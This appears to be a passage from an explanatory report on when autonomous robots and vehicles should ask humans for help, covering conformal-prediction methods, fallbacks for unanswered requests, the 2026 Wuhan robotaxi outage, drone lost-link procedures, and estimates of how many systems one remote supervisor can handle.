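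The method works because a new case that resembles the old ones is equally likely to take any of the 401 places in the combined ranking, as *Design-based conformal prediction* (2023) explains. The chance that its score is no higher than the 341st is therefore at least 341/401, or just over 85%. Whenever that happens, the options the robot keeps include the correct action.

This holds even for a poor model, although the robot then needs help more often. When Ren and colleagues switched to GPT-3.5, which was biased towards options labelled D and E over A and B, the share of correct plans stayed at 87%, but the robot needed help in 86% of cases instead of 67%.

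The 85% is an average over possible calibration sets and over situations. An unlucky calibration set can give a lower rate. Ren and colleagues wanted to be 99% sure of reaching the target with the set they had, so they calibrated to a stricter error level. With 400 cases, that level is about 11% instead of 15%, which moves the cut-off to around the 357th score. Because the rate is also averaged over situations, a robot that succeeds in 95% of common cases and 45% of rare ones still reaches 85% if a fifth of its cases are rare.

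#### Results on real robots

Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo on a robot arm that sorted toy food over several steps, and on a mobile robot in an office kitchen. They compared it with a simpler method that adds options until their combined probability reaches a set level.

| Task | Method | Target | Tasks completed | Trials with a request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food | KnowNo | 75% | 74% | 92% |
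| Sorting food | Simpler method | – | 72% | 100% |
| Sorting food | No help | – | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen | KnowNo | 85% | 76% | 67% |
| Kitchen | Simpler method | – | 75% | 81% |
| Kitchen | No help | – | 51% | 0% |

Asking for help greatly improved the results, and KnowNo needed fewer requests than the simpler method for about the same success. The request rates are high partly because the researchers deliberately made many instructions ambiguous. In the kitchen, the robot chose a correct plan in 87% of trials but completed only 76% of tasks. KnowNo's guarantee assumes that the robot can carry out the plan it chooses and that the person answers correctly.

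#### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Yuan and colleagues drop the assumption that the robot can carry out its plan. Their robot predicts the outcomes of ten possible movements, and a language model compares them with the instruction. If several outcomes fit, the robot asks what the user meant. If the only option left is "none of the above", it asks a person to take control and show it what to do. On ambiguous instructions, asking for clarification raised the success rate by 15 percentage points over an earlier method that did not calibrate the model's confidence. The researchers probably understate the human effort, because they counted answering a question as a single step of intervention.

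*INSIGHT* (2025) treats conformal prediction as a useful baseline, but argues that robots need methods designed for acting over many steps. It trains a model to use changes in a robot's uncertainty over time to recognise when the robot needs help.

Liu and colleagues calibrate on whole tasks instead of single decisions. They run a set of tasks at each possible threshold, count the failures, and accept a threshold only if so few failures would be very unlikely for a robot that misses the target success rate. For example, a robot that fails 20% of its tasks has about a 0.2% chance of failing 9 or fewer out of 100. Among the accepted thresholds, they choose the one with the fewest requests for help. The robots reached their targets in 11 of 12 settings, but those targets ranged from 80% down to 35%, so a robot could meet the lowest target and still fail most of its tasks.

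### When new cases differ from the calibration cases

Conformal prediction assumes that new cases resemble the calibration cases, and a novel situation by definition does not. Suppose engineers calibrate the delivery robot in summer, and in November wet leaves hide the edge of the kerb. The robot may be as confident as before, but its confidence is now less reliable, and the stored scores do not show this.

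Rahaman, Deshmukh and Hota (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, write that such guarantees "collapse" once the environment changes. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) finds that the guarantee fails when the images change, and can fail even when only the proportions of diagnoses change.

One reply is that a small change does only a little damage. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) proves a limit on the loss, and *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) writes the result as a formula. In simplified notation:

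chance of keeping the right answer ≥ 1 − ε − Σ wᵢ × dᵢ

Here dᵢ measures, from 0 to 1, how far the new case differs statistically from calibration case i, and wᵢ is the weight the designer gives that case. If every d is 0.1 and the weights are equal, the guarantee falls from 85% to about 75%. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) points out that giving recent cases more weight can reduce this loss. But nobody knows d for a hazard that has never appeared before, and if d is close to 1, the formula guarantees nothing.

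Engineers can also try to measure the change or prepare for it. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (Correia and Louizos, 2025) shows how to use unlabelled new cases to estimate the loss, but the robot would have to meet a number of leaf-covered kerbs first. Rahaman and colleagues use a generative model to represent changed surroundings and leave a margin for that model's errors. Their vehicle stayed safe through several kinds of change in a simulator, but it's unclear how well the margin would cover a change that the model represents badly.

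Zhao and colleagues take a different approach and update the cut-off after each human answer:

new q = old q + step size × (miss − ε)

The miss value is 1 if the correct action was outside the range the robot considered likely, and 0 otherwise. With a step size of 0.1 and a permitted error of 10%, each miss raises q by 0.09, and each range that includes the correct action lowers it by 0.01. A miss therefore makes the robot more cautious, and it takes nine correct ranges to bring q back to its earlier value.

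When the simulated expert switched to a new target location for the cup, this method immediately raised the share of steps with an intervention from about 20% to 60%. The robot then learned the new goal faster than one relying on disagreement among models. The two methods did about equally well when the researchers changed the robot's starting position. The guarantee applies only to the long-run average. In the main experiments, the expert also gave feedback at about 20% of steps even when the robot did not ask, which is a lot for a method meant to reduce supervision.

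These replies help when changes are small or gradual, or after people have seen some of the new cases. None of them protects the robot the first time it meets a leaf-covered kerb. To protect it then, the designer needs rules that do not depend on confidence, such as requiring the robot to ask for help before it enters a road or whenever it leaves its operating domain.

### Learning from each answer

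An answer can also spare the supervisor future requests if the system learns from it. ThriftyDAgger, the method of Hoque and colleagues, works like this:

1. A person demonstrates the task a few dozen times, and the robot learns to imitate them.
2. The robot works alone until its novelty or risk signal passes a threshold, then hands control to the supervisor.
3. The supervisor steers until the robot would choose nearly the same action and its estimated risk is well below the level that triggered the request.
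4. The robot adds the supervisor's actions to its training data and retrains.

In a simulated task of threading a ring over a peg, the robot trained with ThriftyDAgger succeeded alone in 73 of 100 attempts. A robot that learned only from demonstrations, with about the same amount of human data, succeeded in 24. A third, whose supervisor watched constantly and chose when to step in, succeeded in 57. The ThriftyDAgger robot therefore seems to have asked for help at moments that were especially useful to learn from. When it could also ask for help after training, it succeeded in all 20 attempts.

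Requests did not always become rarer after training. On a real robot threading a cable around pegs, interventions fell from 1.42 per successful run during training to 0.40 afterwards. On the ring task, they rose from 0.88 to 1.35. The budget may be part of the reason. The researchers set the thresholds to flag roughly the most unusual or risky 1% of moments, which in a run of 100 steps means about one request for each signal, however good the robot is. A designer who wants requests to fall has to tie the threshold to a fixed level of risk or keep lowering the budget.

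Liu and colleagues keep the target success rate fixed and store each correction for the robot to look up later. Over successive rounds, the robot succeeded more often while making fewer requests for help. Each batch of corrections also changes how the robot behaves, which invalidates the old threshold, so the researchers recalibrate with fresh cases every time. A company would have to include that work when calculating how much supervision the method saves.

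The requests that remain tend to be harder, because the system learns the common and simple cases first. Suppose a fleet sends 1,000 requests a month, of which 900 take 10 seconds to answer and 100 take a minute. If learning removes 90% of the 10-second requests, total requests fall by 81%, from 1,000 to 190, but the supervisors' work falls by only 54%. The average answer then takes 36 seconds instead of 15. Motional's mix of requests shifted in a similar way as its cars became better at getting around stationary obstacles.

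A robot that learns from the help it requests, but asks only when it is uncertain, gets no corrections for its confident errors. It can keep making those errors however many questions people answer.

### Asking too much and asking too little

A system can ask for help with cases it already handles, or fail without asking. Liang, Zhang and Fisac (2024) measured both faults in *Introspective Planning*, using household instructions and a target success rate of 85%. Their own method gives the language model worked examples that explain why an action is right, and they tested it with and without conformal prediction.

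| Method | Success | Asked for help | Asked when the task was clear | Overconfident or wrong when it did not ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 84.5% | 77.5% | 51.3% | 35.3% |
| Worked examples with conformal prediction | 87.5% | 63.0% | 6.4% | 21.6% |
| Worked examples alone | 96.5% | 67.5% | 0.0% | 3.8% |

KnowNo came within half a point of its target but still showed both faults. A different threshold would probably have reduced one fault and worsened the other, whereas better reasoning reduced both. The method with no statistical guarantee made the fewest mistakes of either kind. Designers still need calibration to set the success rate in advance, but they also need a good model.

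When a system asks for help too often, supervisors approve nearly all its proposals unchanged and answer faster and faster. They may stop reading what they approve, as many programmers do with permission prompts in coding tools. Often the system has solved the problem before the answer arrives. Requests may also come all at once, as when Waymo's cars sent its staff a flood of confirmation requests during a power cut in San Francisco.

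When a system asks for help too rarely, it fails without requesting help first, and its logged confidence stays high until just before the failure. Requests may fall from month to month while the number of incidents stays the same. A falling request rate can mean that the system has learned or that it has become overconfident, so designers should also track the share of failures that followed a request.

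People can look for errors the system made confidently by reviewing a random sample of the decisions it made alone. If reviewers find no errors in 300 such decisions, they can be about 95% confident that the true error rate is below 1%. Any errors they find can go into the training data, which would otherwise contain only the cases the system doubted.

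## Planning for the case where nobody answers

A request for help may get no reply because the supervisor is busy with another vehicle or the message never arrived. Before it asks, the system therefore needs a deadline for the reply and a fallback that it can carry out alone if no reply comes by then. Without these, a car that gets no answer may end up somewhere no designer would have chosen.

### Setting the deadline

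The deadline is the last moment when the fallback would still work, which is often well before the car reaches the hazard. In the earlier example, a car at 10 metres per second had 30 seconds before it reached a road closure 300 metres ahead. Suppose the last lay-by is 180 metres ahead, and the car needs 80 metres to signal, slow down and pull in. It has to start doing so within 100 metres, so the supervisor has only 10 seconds to answer.

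If the car misses the lay-by, it can still stop in its lane. Stopping takes 15 metres with the braking figures used earlier, so the car can wait 28.5 seconds for an answer. The lay-by is the better fallback, but the car loses that option sooner. A designer who gives the supervisor 28 seconds to get more answers is choosing to have the car stop in its lane whenever no answer comes.

Short deadlines also make the system use its fallback often. Suppose response times are exponentially distributed with a mean of 8 seconds, so that the chance of waiting longer than t seconds is e^(−t/8). Then 29% of answers miss a 10-second deadline. If a busy evening raises the mean to 60 seconds, 85% miss it. The fallback therefore needs as much testing as ordinary driving.

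The request can stay open after the deadline. Once the car is in the lay-by, the supervisor can take several minutes to choose a detour. But an answer to the original request may now be dangerous. If the supervisor approves a lane change at 9 seconds and the approval arrives at 12, the car will already be pulling in. Each request should carry a number and an expiry time, so that the car can discard a late answer and the supervisor can see that it did.

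### Why a broken link looks like a busy supervisor

As with an unused veto, the car cannot tell from silence alone whether the network lost a message or the supervisor is still busy.

Engineers can narrow down why nobody is answering with a *heartbeat*, a short signal that the control centre sends every second or so. If the heartbeat stops, either the link or the centre's computers have failed. If it continues, the delay is probably on the human side. The heartbeat can still mislead, because a congested network may carry it but not the video, leaving the supervisor with a frozen picture.

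Whether the staff are busy or the link has failed, the car gets no answer by the deadline, so it needs the same fallback in both cases. Later, a car in a lay-by can wait its turn if the link works. If the link has failed, it may have to drive to a place where staff can collect it.

A broken link can also create the overload, because every car may send its request at once when the network comes back after a short failure. If a hundred cars repeat their requests every 5 seconds, the centre receives 1,200 messages a minute. Cars should therefore wait longer before each repeat, and the increase should be random so that they don't all try again together.

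### Six fallbacks compared

| Fallback | Safe when | Creates the danger when |
|---|---|---|
| Stop in place | The vehicle is slow and others can see it and get past | It stands in fast traffic, round a bend or on a railway crossing |
| Pull over | Sensors and steering work, and there is free space at the side | The fault affects the sensors, or the hard shoulder is full or missing |
| Return home | The way back is clear and the battery is sufficient | The wind has changed, something blocks the route or "home" has moved |
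| Continue the last plan | The plan is recent and short, and others know it | The situation has changed, or the plan leads to something irreversible |
| Continue with less speed or scope | The system can leave out the risky parts | A slow vehicle obstructs fast traffic, or the reduced mode never ends |
| Spacecraft safe mode | The craft can survive for days with little activity | It interrupts a manoeuvre that nobody can repeat |

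Stopping in place is the simplest fallback and needs the fewest working parts. A delivery robot on a wide pavement can stop almost anywhere, but a car that stops on an expressway transfers the risk to the drivers behind it. A driver at 80 km/h who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs about 83 metres to stop. If a bend hides the stationary car until it is 60 metres away, the driver hits it at about 54 km/h.

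Pulling over removes most of that risk but is harder for the vehicle, which may have to cross a lane of traffic. A car that has lost its cameras should probably stop where it is, because moving without them is worse. If a car has lost only its link, it can still see and steer, so it should rarely need to stop in a live lane.

Returning home suits aircraft, but it takes energy. A drone that flies at 15 metres per second and is 6 kilometres from home needs 400 seconds to get back in still air, and 600 seconds against a wind of 5 metres per second. If it turns round in that wind with charge for only 450 seconds, it comes down 1.5 kilometres short. If it took off from a boat, the boat may also have moved, leaving it nowhere to land.

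A system that gets no answer can avoid sudden changes by continuing its last plan. DARPA's CODE aircraft achieved more by replanning for the same objectives. Both approaches rely on instructions that are getting older. A survey flight can keep photographing fields for an hour, but a robot's approval to cross a road should expire within seconds.

A reduced plan is often a good compromise. Without a link, the delivery robot could continue along pavements at half speed without crossing any roads. The plan needs a time limit, because otherwise a radio fault that nobody notices would make unsupervised operation routine.

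The right fallback depends on the place as well as the fault, so designers can store one for every stretch of the map. A car might continue slowly to the next exit on an elevated road but stop at the kerb in a quiet street. The car should have its current fallback ready before it sends a request, and should be able to carry it out using only the equipment and data on board.

#### Safe mode in space

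The safing described earlier usually puts a spacecraft into safe mode. The craft typically switches off its instruments, turns its solar panels towards the Sun, points an antenna at Earth and waits. Little happens in empty space, so it can wait for days if it has enough power and stays at a tolerable temperature.

A spacecraft that waits for instructions after a fault can miss an event it was sent to observe. New Horizons entered safe mode on 4 July 2015, ten days before it passed Pluto, after its main computer took on too many tasks at once. The team needed about three days to resume science. That delay was acceptable then, but during the flyby it would have meant losing most of the close observations. For those days, the engineers programmed the craft to correct a fault itself and rejoin its timed sequence instead of waiting for Earth.

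Many spacecraft also carry a command-loss timer. If no command arrives for a set number of days, the craft tries its backup receivers in case the fault is in its own equipment. Voyager 2 has a similar protection. In July 2023, a wrong command turned its antenna two degrees away from Earth. Engineers restored contact in early August with a powerful transmission, but if that had failed, the craft would have realigned its antenna automatically in October.

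### The Wuhan outage

On the evening of 31 March 2026, driverless taxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in traffic across the Chinese city of Wuhan. Zhang (2026), in *Apollo Go autonomous vehicles stall in Wuhan, causing traffic disruption*, reports that police began receiving emergency calls at about 8:57 p.m. Videos showed cars on main roads and elevated highways with their hazard lights flashing as other drivers steered round them.

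A traffic police officer said that the outage affected at least 100 cars, according to The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*. Other accounts range from 80 to 200. Police reported no injuries, but the stationary cars caused crashes. Caixin Global (2026) mentions minor collisions, and Wang's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* describes videos of cars that other vehicles had hit from behind.

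One passenger, Lu Guanggu, told Wang that his car stopped abruptly on an elevated section of the Third Ring Road. A journey that should have taken about 20 minutes took nearly two hours. The app still showed the trip as active, and after half an hour a recorded voice in the car mentioned a "network issue". He could open the doors, but lorries were passing on both sides. HK01's *蘿蔔快跑癱瘓？* adds that the system repeatedly cut off his calls from the back-seat screen. At about 10 p.m. the car drove itself to the hard shoulder. Police and an Apollo Go driver reached him an hour later.

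Another passenger saw a message on the screen that staff would arrive within five minutes, but nobody came, The Republic reports. After ten minutes the passenger pressed the SOS button, reached an agent in well under a minute and left the car, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). An overloaded call centre or a patchy network could explain why one passenger got through and another didn't. A passenger's emergency call is also a request for help, so it needs its own fallback, such as passing to the city's emergency line if nobody answers within 30 seconds.

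Apollo Go suspended its whole Wuhan service the next day. Carscoops reports that four government bodies then summoned eight companies and ordered them to inspect their own operations, and that China stopped issuing new robotaxi licences. *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis après les incidents* (San Vicente, 2026) reports that authorisations resumed in July. By 3 August, passengers could again call cars in three Wuhan districts, according to 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026).

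#### Two accounts of the cause

Police gave "system failure" as their preliminary explanation and did not elaborate. The press has since published two fuller accounts, which don't agree.

In one version, the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a strategy of stopping in place. 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), published a hundred days after the outage, gives this version but cites no investigation. The explanation agrees with the recorded message about the network. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, had also told Wang that a communication failure was more likely than a fault in the driving software, but he was inferring this from how many cars had stopped together.

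In the other account, Baidu's own engineers caused the stop. NOWnews' *中國百輛「蘿蔔快跑」癱瘓釀事故初步原因曝！傳北京停發牌照*, citing Nikkei Asia and Reuters, reports a preliminary finding that engineers had, without authorisation, ordered the cars to stop where they were and collect data. Carscoops attributes the same claim to an unnamed source. Investigators were due to finish their report by the end of May.

Neither account has been officially confirmed. Wuhan's transport bureau promised in April to publish its findings, but they do not appear to be public. FintecDaily reported in September that Baidu had still not disclosed the cause.

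The two accounts point to different faults in the design. If the cars lost contact, their fallback was wrong for an elevated road. If engineers sent the command, the cars carried out an instruction that they should have checked against their own limits, and the damage happened because the link was working. A rule enforced on board could cover both cases by forbidding a car to stop in a live lane while it can still reach the side of the road safely.

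Lu's car was evidently able to reach the shoulder by 10 p.m. Wang reports that it moved only after the SOS system responded, which suggests that it had been waiting for someone to tell it to. Zhu also thought the cars should ideally have pulled over.

### What the Chinese standard requires

China now has a mandatory safety standard relevant to this failure, GB 44721-2026. It covers cars and goods vehicles at Level 3, where a driver must be ready to take over, and Level 4, where the system needs no driver within its operating domain. The industry ministry opened the draft for comment in June 2026, and *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an unofficial guide, gives 30 July as the date of issue. The standard takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to a Xinhua report, *自动驾驶系统安全要求国家标准发布* (唐 and 周, 2026). Under the draft, already approved models have until 1 August 2028 to comply (Internet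 Info Agency, 2026).

As paraphrased in the hundred-day article on 凤凰网, the draft requires the system to carry out a reasonable control strategy with its local equipment when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails. It may not leave the problem to remote staff. Internet Info Agency similarly reports that Level 4 systems must manage risk without relying on remote assistance for the driving itself.

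TechNode reports that the authorities have published the final text, which includes requirements for remote assistance. The ministry's summary, as given in IT之家's *我国首部 L3/L4 智能网联汽车自动驾驶系统安全要求强制性国标正式发布，2027 年 7 月起实施*, mentions rules for triggering and carrying out a minimal-risk strategy. The summary doesn't repeat the clause on failed communication, so that clause's final wording remains unconfirmed.

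The summary does include a general requirement that the system be at least as safe as a competent and attentive driver. Such a driver would not stop in the middle of an elevated road because their phone had lost its signal. However, "reasonable" is open to interpretation. Stopping in the lane may be reasonable in a narrow street at 20 km/h, and testers will have to decide when it no longer is. Baidu knows the requirements well, since one of its Apollo companies helped draft them, according to Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety*.

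*Chinese Automated Driving Standards* describes Shanghai rules, in force since 30 October 2026, that require an operator to send staff to an immobilised driverless test vehicle within 15 minutes. That is practical for a single breakdown. In an outage like Wuhan's, however, an operator might need to send a hundred crews at once, and they would have to get through the traffic jam the cars had caused. The crews' arrival is much less urgent if the cars have a fallback that clears the road.

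### How drones handle a lost link

Aviation has dealt with this problem for longer, because an aircraft that loses its pilot's signal keeps flying. A typical small drone hovers for a few seconds in case the signal returns. It then climbs to a height the operator set before take-off, flies straight back and lands. The climb should take it over trees and buildings, but it may hit one if the operator set the height too low.

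Larger uncrewed aircraft share the sky with airliners, so their operators agree a lost-link procedure with air traffic control before the flight. A common version works like this:

1. The aircraft broadcasts a code that tells controllers it has lost its link. In the United States, the code is 7400.
2. It keeps its current course and height for an agreed number of minutes.
3. It flies an agreed route to a holding point and circles there while it tries to reconnect.
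4. If the link does not return by a set time, it flies on to an agreed landing site.

The aircraft's software might find a better option, such as a closer airfield, but controllers have to keep other aircraft out of its way and can't find out what it will do next. If it flies at 60 metres per second, in ten minutes it can be anywhere within 36 kilometres, an area of about 4,100 square kilometres. If controllers know its route, they can clear a strip 36 kilometres long and 18.6 kilometres wide, allowing 9.3 kilometres (5 nautical miles) on either side. The strip covers about 670 square kilometres, a sixth of that area.

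Here, agility makes the whole airspace less safe, even if each choice looks good for the aircraft that makes it. The designer can still allow for surprises by agreeing on exceptions in advance, such as a second route for when the first has a thunderstorm.

Several aircraft with the same fallback can also endanger one another. If twenty drones lose the same link and all return at 50 metres to one landing pad, they may collide above it. Operators can prevent this by giving each drone its own height and landing time.

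Drivers have no flight plan showing what a robotaxi will do, so it is predictable to them if it acts like a sensible driver with engine trouble, who signals, slows down gradually and pulls over. If it stops in a fast lane instead, the drivers behind may see its hazard lights too late.

### Testing with the link cut

Some test standards already cover parts of this. Shanghai's plan for testing cars without a safety driver (上海市经济和信息化委员会, *上海市无驾驶（安全）员智能网联汽车测试技术方案*, 2023) sets requirements for recognising failures, responding safely and reaching a minimal-risk condition. A Beijing draft for closed test tracks (北京市市场监督管理局, *智能网联汽车封闭试验场地测试技术规范 第1部分*) lists tests of the minimal-risk strategy and of communication between car and cloud. ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2025) specifies test procedures for remote support of slow Level 4 vehicles on fixed routes.

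A car that passes alone on a track may still contribute to a jam when a hundred others fail with it. Random testing can also miss the worst moments. If a car spends 2% of its time in places where stopping is dangerous, 100 cuts at random times have a 13% chance of missing all of them. A more demanding procedure would go through these steps:

1. **Choose the worst moments.** These include the middle of a lane change, a tunnel, a railway crossing, an elevated road, and the second after a supervisor has approved a manoeuvre. For each, write down in advance where the car may come to rest and how soon it must get there.
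2. **Cut the link.** Cut both directions, then each one separately. Also make the link unreliable. If the car declares a failure after 5 seconds of silence, a link that returns for a moment every 4 seconds will never trigger the fallback, even if no useful picture gets through.
3. **Delay the answers.** Send some just before the deadline, some just after and some a minute late. The car should act only on those that arrive in time.
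4. **Send a bad command.** Order the car to stop in a fast lane and check whether its onboard limits prevent it. This covers the second account of Wuhan.
5. **Fail many vehicles at once.** Simulate the whole fleet at positions recorded on a real evening, then repeat with a few real cars on closed roads. Include the call centre and the recovery crews.
6. **Restore the link.** Check that the cars don't carry out old commands, set off together or flood the centre with requests.

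In every run, testers should record where each vehicle came to rest: parked, on the shoulder, in a live lane or on a crossing. They should also record how long it took to get there, whether a passenger could get out safely, and how long the passenger waited to hear a human voice and then for someone to arrive.

Testers should report the expected number of dangerous stops across the whole fleet as well as the pass rate. If each car reaches a safe place in 99% of link cuts and a fleet of 1,000 loses its link at once, about 10 cars will stop somewhere dangerous. Those cars may be close together, because a road without a hard shoulder can leave every car on it with nowhere safe to stop. Testers should therefore map where the cars stop, so they can see where dangerous stops cluster and which stretches of road need a different fallback.

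## Working out how many systems one person can supervise

A company can reduce unanswered requests by putting more supervisors on duty, but each one adds to its costs. Researchers use *fan-out* to mean the number of systems one person can serve at an acceptable level of performance. Two measurements are enough for a rough estimate, but it is usually too high.

### Neglect time and interaction time

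Olsen and Goodrich, who proposed the estimate in 2003, looked at how a supervisor moves between robots. *Neglect time* is how long a robot keeps performing acceptably without human attention. *Interaction time* is how long the supervisor then needs to get the robot ready to be left alone again. During one robot's neglect time, the supervisor can serve as many others as there are interaction times in that period. Adding the first robot gives:

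fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If a robot can work alone for 10 minutes and then needs 1 minute of attention, one person can supervise 10 / 1 + 1 = 11 robots.

The formula also works for cars. Hickert, Li and Wu (2021), in *Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic*, consider a remote supervisor who takes over whenever a car merges onto a motorway. They assume that each car merges once per 18-minute trip and that each merge takes one minute of attention. The neglect time is therefore 17 minutes and the fan-out is 18, if the merges follow one another without gaps or overlaps.

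In practice, requests for help come at irregular intervals. A supervisor with 11 robots has no free time, so whenever two robots need help at once, one has to wait. Neglect time also depends on the surroundings. A delivery robot that runs for 10 minutes without help on a quiet pavement might run for only 3 at a street market, which would cut the fan-out from 11 to 4.

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add waiting time to the formula:

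fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

With 1 minute of waiting, the fan-out falls from 11 to 10 / 2 + 1 = 6. A drone may wait because the supervisor is helping another one, needs time to get used to a new situation, or has not noticed that the drone needs help. In simulations, including these waits lowered the predicted capacity by up to 67%, mainly because the supervisor lost awareness of the situation. Capacity still fell by 36% when the drones were highly automated and the supervisor dealt only with exceptions.

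The formula treats all waiting alike, although its causes have different effects. A drone that waits while the supervisor works out what it is doing takes up time that other drones could have had, but while a drone waits in a queue, the supervisor is already doing useful work elsewhere. The formula is therefore a reasonable guide for one person with a few drones, but a team that shares a queue needs a different calculation.

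### Experiments with missiles, aircraft and a swarm

Cummings and Guerlain (2007), in *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles*, tested 42 US Navy personnel in a simulator. Each person redirected 8, 12 or 16 missiles in flight to new targets while also doing other tasks. With 16 missiles, they did significantly worse on three measures of performance and were less aware of the situation. The researchers compare this with air traffic control, where other studies had found a similar decline between about 10 and 17 aircraft.

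They also suggest that performance is likely to suffer once a supervisor is busy more than 70% of the time, a limit that designers can apply to other systems. In the example with a fan-out of 11, each robot takes up one eleventh of the supervisor's time. Seven robots take up 64% and eight take up 73%, so the practical limit is seven.

One person can supervise many more systems by directing them in groups. In *Can a Single Human Supervise a Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) report on a DARPA field exercise in which one commander used a mixed swarm of ground robots and drones at a US Army urban training site. An algorithm estimated the commander's overall workload from five components. The estimate often crossed the threshold for overload, but the commander still completed the missions.

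These results are compatible because the commander did not have to follow 100 robots individually. If 100 robots work in five groups, the commander tracks five tasks, and losing one robot may not matter much. A robotaxi centre can't group its cars this way when each has its own passenger and problem. The field exercise is also weak evidence about routine work, since a trained commander may cope with short periods of overload during a mission but not during eight-hour shifts all year.

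### A team that shares one queue

In a remote-assistance centre, any free agent can usually answer a request from any car. Call centres work the same way and use the Erlang C formula to estimate how many staff they need. Goodall (2024) applies the formula to remote operators in *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems*.

Let N be the number of agents on duty. Let A be the average number of agents the requests would keep busy, which is the number of requests per hour multiplied by the hours each one takes. The probability that a request has to wait is:

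P(wait) = X / (1 + A + A²/2! + … + Aᴺ⁻¹/(N − 1)! + X)

where X = (Aᴺ / N!) × N / (N − A)

If answer times vary as the formula assumes, requests that aren't answered immediately wait an average of (time per answer) / (N − A).

Waymo, for example, has reported 3,000 vehicles and about 70 agents on duty. The request rate and answer time are not public, so suppose each vehicle sends one request per hour and an agent needs one minute to answer. The requests then keep 3,000 / 60 = 50 agents busy on average.

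| Requests per hour | Agents needed on average | Requests that have to wait | Average wait for those requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 50 | 0.5% | 3 seconds |
| 3,600 | 60 | 15% | 6 seconds |
| 3,900 | 65 | 44% | 12 seconds |
| 4,140 | 69 | 86% | 60 seconds |
| 4,500 | 75 | Nearly all | Keeps growing |

With 50 agents busy out of 70, almost every car gets an immediate answer. This depends on all the agents sharing one queue. If the company split them into ten teams of seven, each with a tenth of the cars, 32% of requests would have to wait, for an average of 30 seconds. All seven agents in one team would often be busy while agents in another were idle.

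As the request rate rises, the wait grows slowly at first and then very fast. At 1.5 times the original rate, the cars send 4,500 requests an hour but 70 agents can answer only 4,200, so the backlog grows by 300 an hour without limit. After three hours, 900 requests are waiting and a new one waits almost 13 minutes for an agent. A manager who saw only the original 0.5% might not realise that a 50% increase in demand would overwhelm the centre.

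### Why many requests at once defeat an average ratio

Erlang C assumes that requests arrive independently. This is reasonable when one car meets a badly parked lorry and another meets a police officer on a different street, but not when a power cut, a snowstorm or a software fault affects hundreds of cars at once. Engineers call requests that share a cause in this way *correlated demand*.

In *Beyond Safety Drivers*, Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2020) calculate how many operators a centre needs when requests arrive in batches. In their main case, a batch comes from a single car that expects trouble. The car sends its current state to the centre, software simulates many possible futures, and different operators decide what the car should do in each. The mathematics also applies to a batch of requests from different cars, and they mention disasters as another use.

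If requests arrive in batches of n and there are enough agents to start on all of them at once, the number of busy agents has this variance:

variance = A × (n + 1) / 2

With A = 50 and requests arriving singly, the variance is 50 and the standard deviation is about 7. If the same number of requests per hour arrive in batches of 20, the variance is 525 and the standard deviation is about 23. A centre that staffs for two standard deviations above the average needs 64 agents in the first case and 96 in the second. This is a rough guide, and Daw and colleagues warn that such approximations can fail when batches are rare. Their exact analysis also shows that a manager who treats batches as a higher rate of single requests will always employ too few people.

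Doubling the size of each batch doubles the number of agents the centre needs, but doubling the number of independent batches requires less than twice as many, because quiet and busy moments partly cancel out. For example, drivers in the Los Angeles area cover 2.1 times as many miles as those around Minneapolis, but in the model the area needs only 1.8 times as many agents for equal reliability. A company that expands to a new city therefore gains from sharing its agents between cities. Adding cars in a city it already serves also increases the number that the same power cut will affect.

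An average can be very misleading, as in Goodall's estimate that 19,072 remote operators working in shifts could support all US driving if every vehicle were automated. The estimate assumes that a car needs five minutes of help once every 397 hours, the rate at which Waymo's test cars disengaged in California in 2018. About 12 million vehicles are on US roads at any moment, or roughly 630 for every operator.

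He then imagines an emergency in which every car in Boston needs a remote driver at the same time. Boston has about 147,000 vehicles on the road at any moment. Even if all 19,072 operators were at work and helped nobody else, each would have almost eight cars to handle. The request rate is out of date and comes from test cars, but a more accurate rate would not help much with this problem. If cars needed help half as often on ordinary days, the company would employ fewer operators, and the shortage in an emergency would be worse.

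### The San Francisco power failure

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut off power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the electricity company's customers there. Traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns to cross, but the cars sometimes also sent a request for an agent to confirm that it was safe to go.

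According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The company had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was small, and they had worked during smaller power cuts, but this time they caused a backlog. At a city hearing in March 2026, a Waymo product director said the cars managed the early part of the power cut, but requests increased as it continued into the evening, The Voice of San Francisco reports. Answers took longer than usual, and some cars waited at junctions for them.

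Fortune (2025) describes cars that stopped in the middle of junctions, forcing other drivers to swerve around them. A Mission District resident saw five Waymo cars crowded into the junction outside his home.

#### What happened on the streets

The most detailed public record is SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the city's transport agency filed with state regulators. It gives this sequence:

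- **2:20 p.m.:** The first fire crew reached the burning substation and found a Waymo car blocking traffic. Firefighters had to move it to let other crews in.
- **5:14 p.m.:** An ambulance set out for a call near Natoma Street, and a stopped Waymo car blocked its way. It arrived 40 minutes late.
- **5:32 p.m.:** Firefighters set out for a fire near Grant Avenue. A Waymo car blocked one of their vehicles, and at 5:53 a dispatcher was still on hold with the company.
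- **5:55 p.m.:** Waymo suspended its service.
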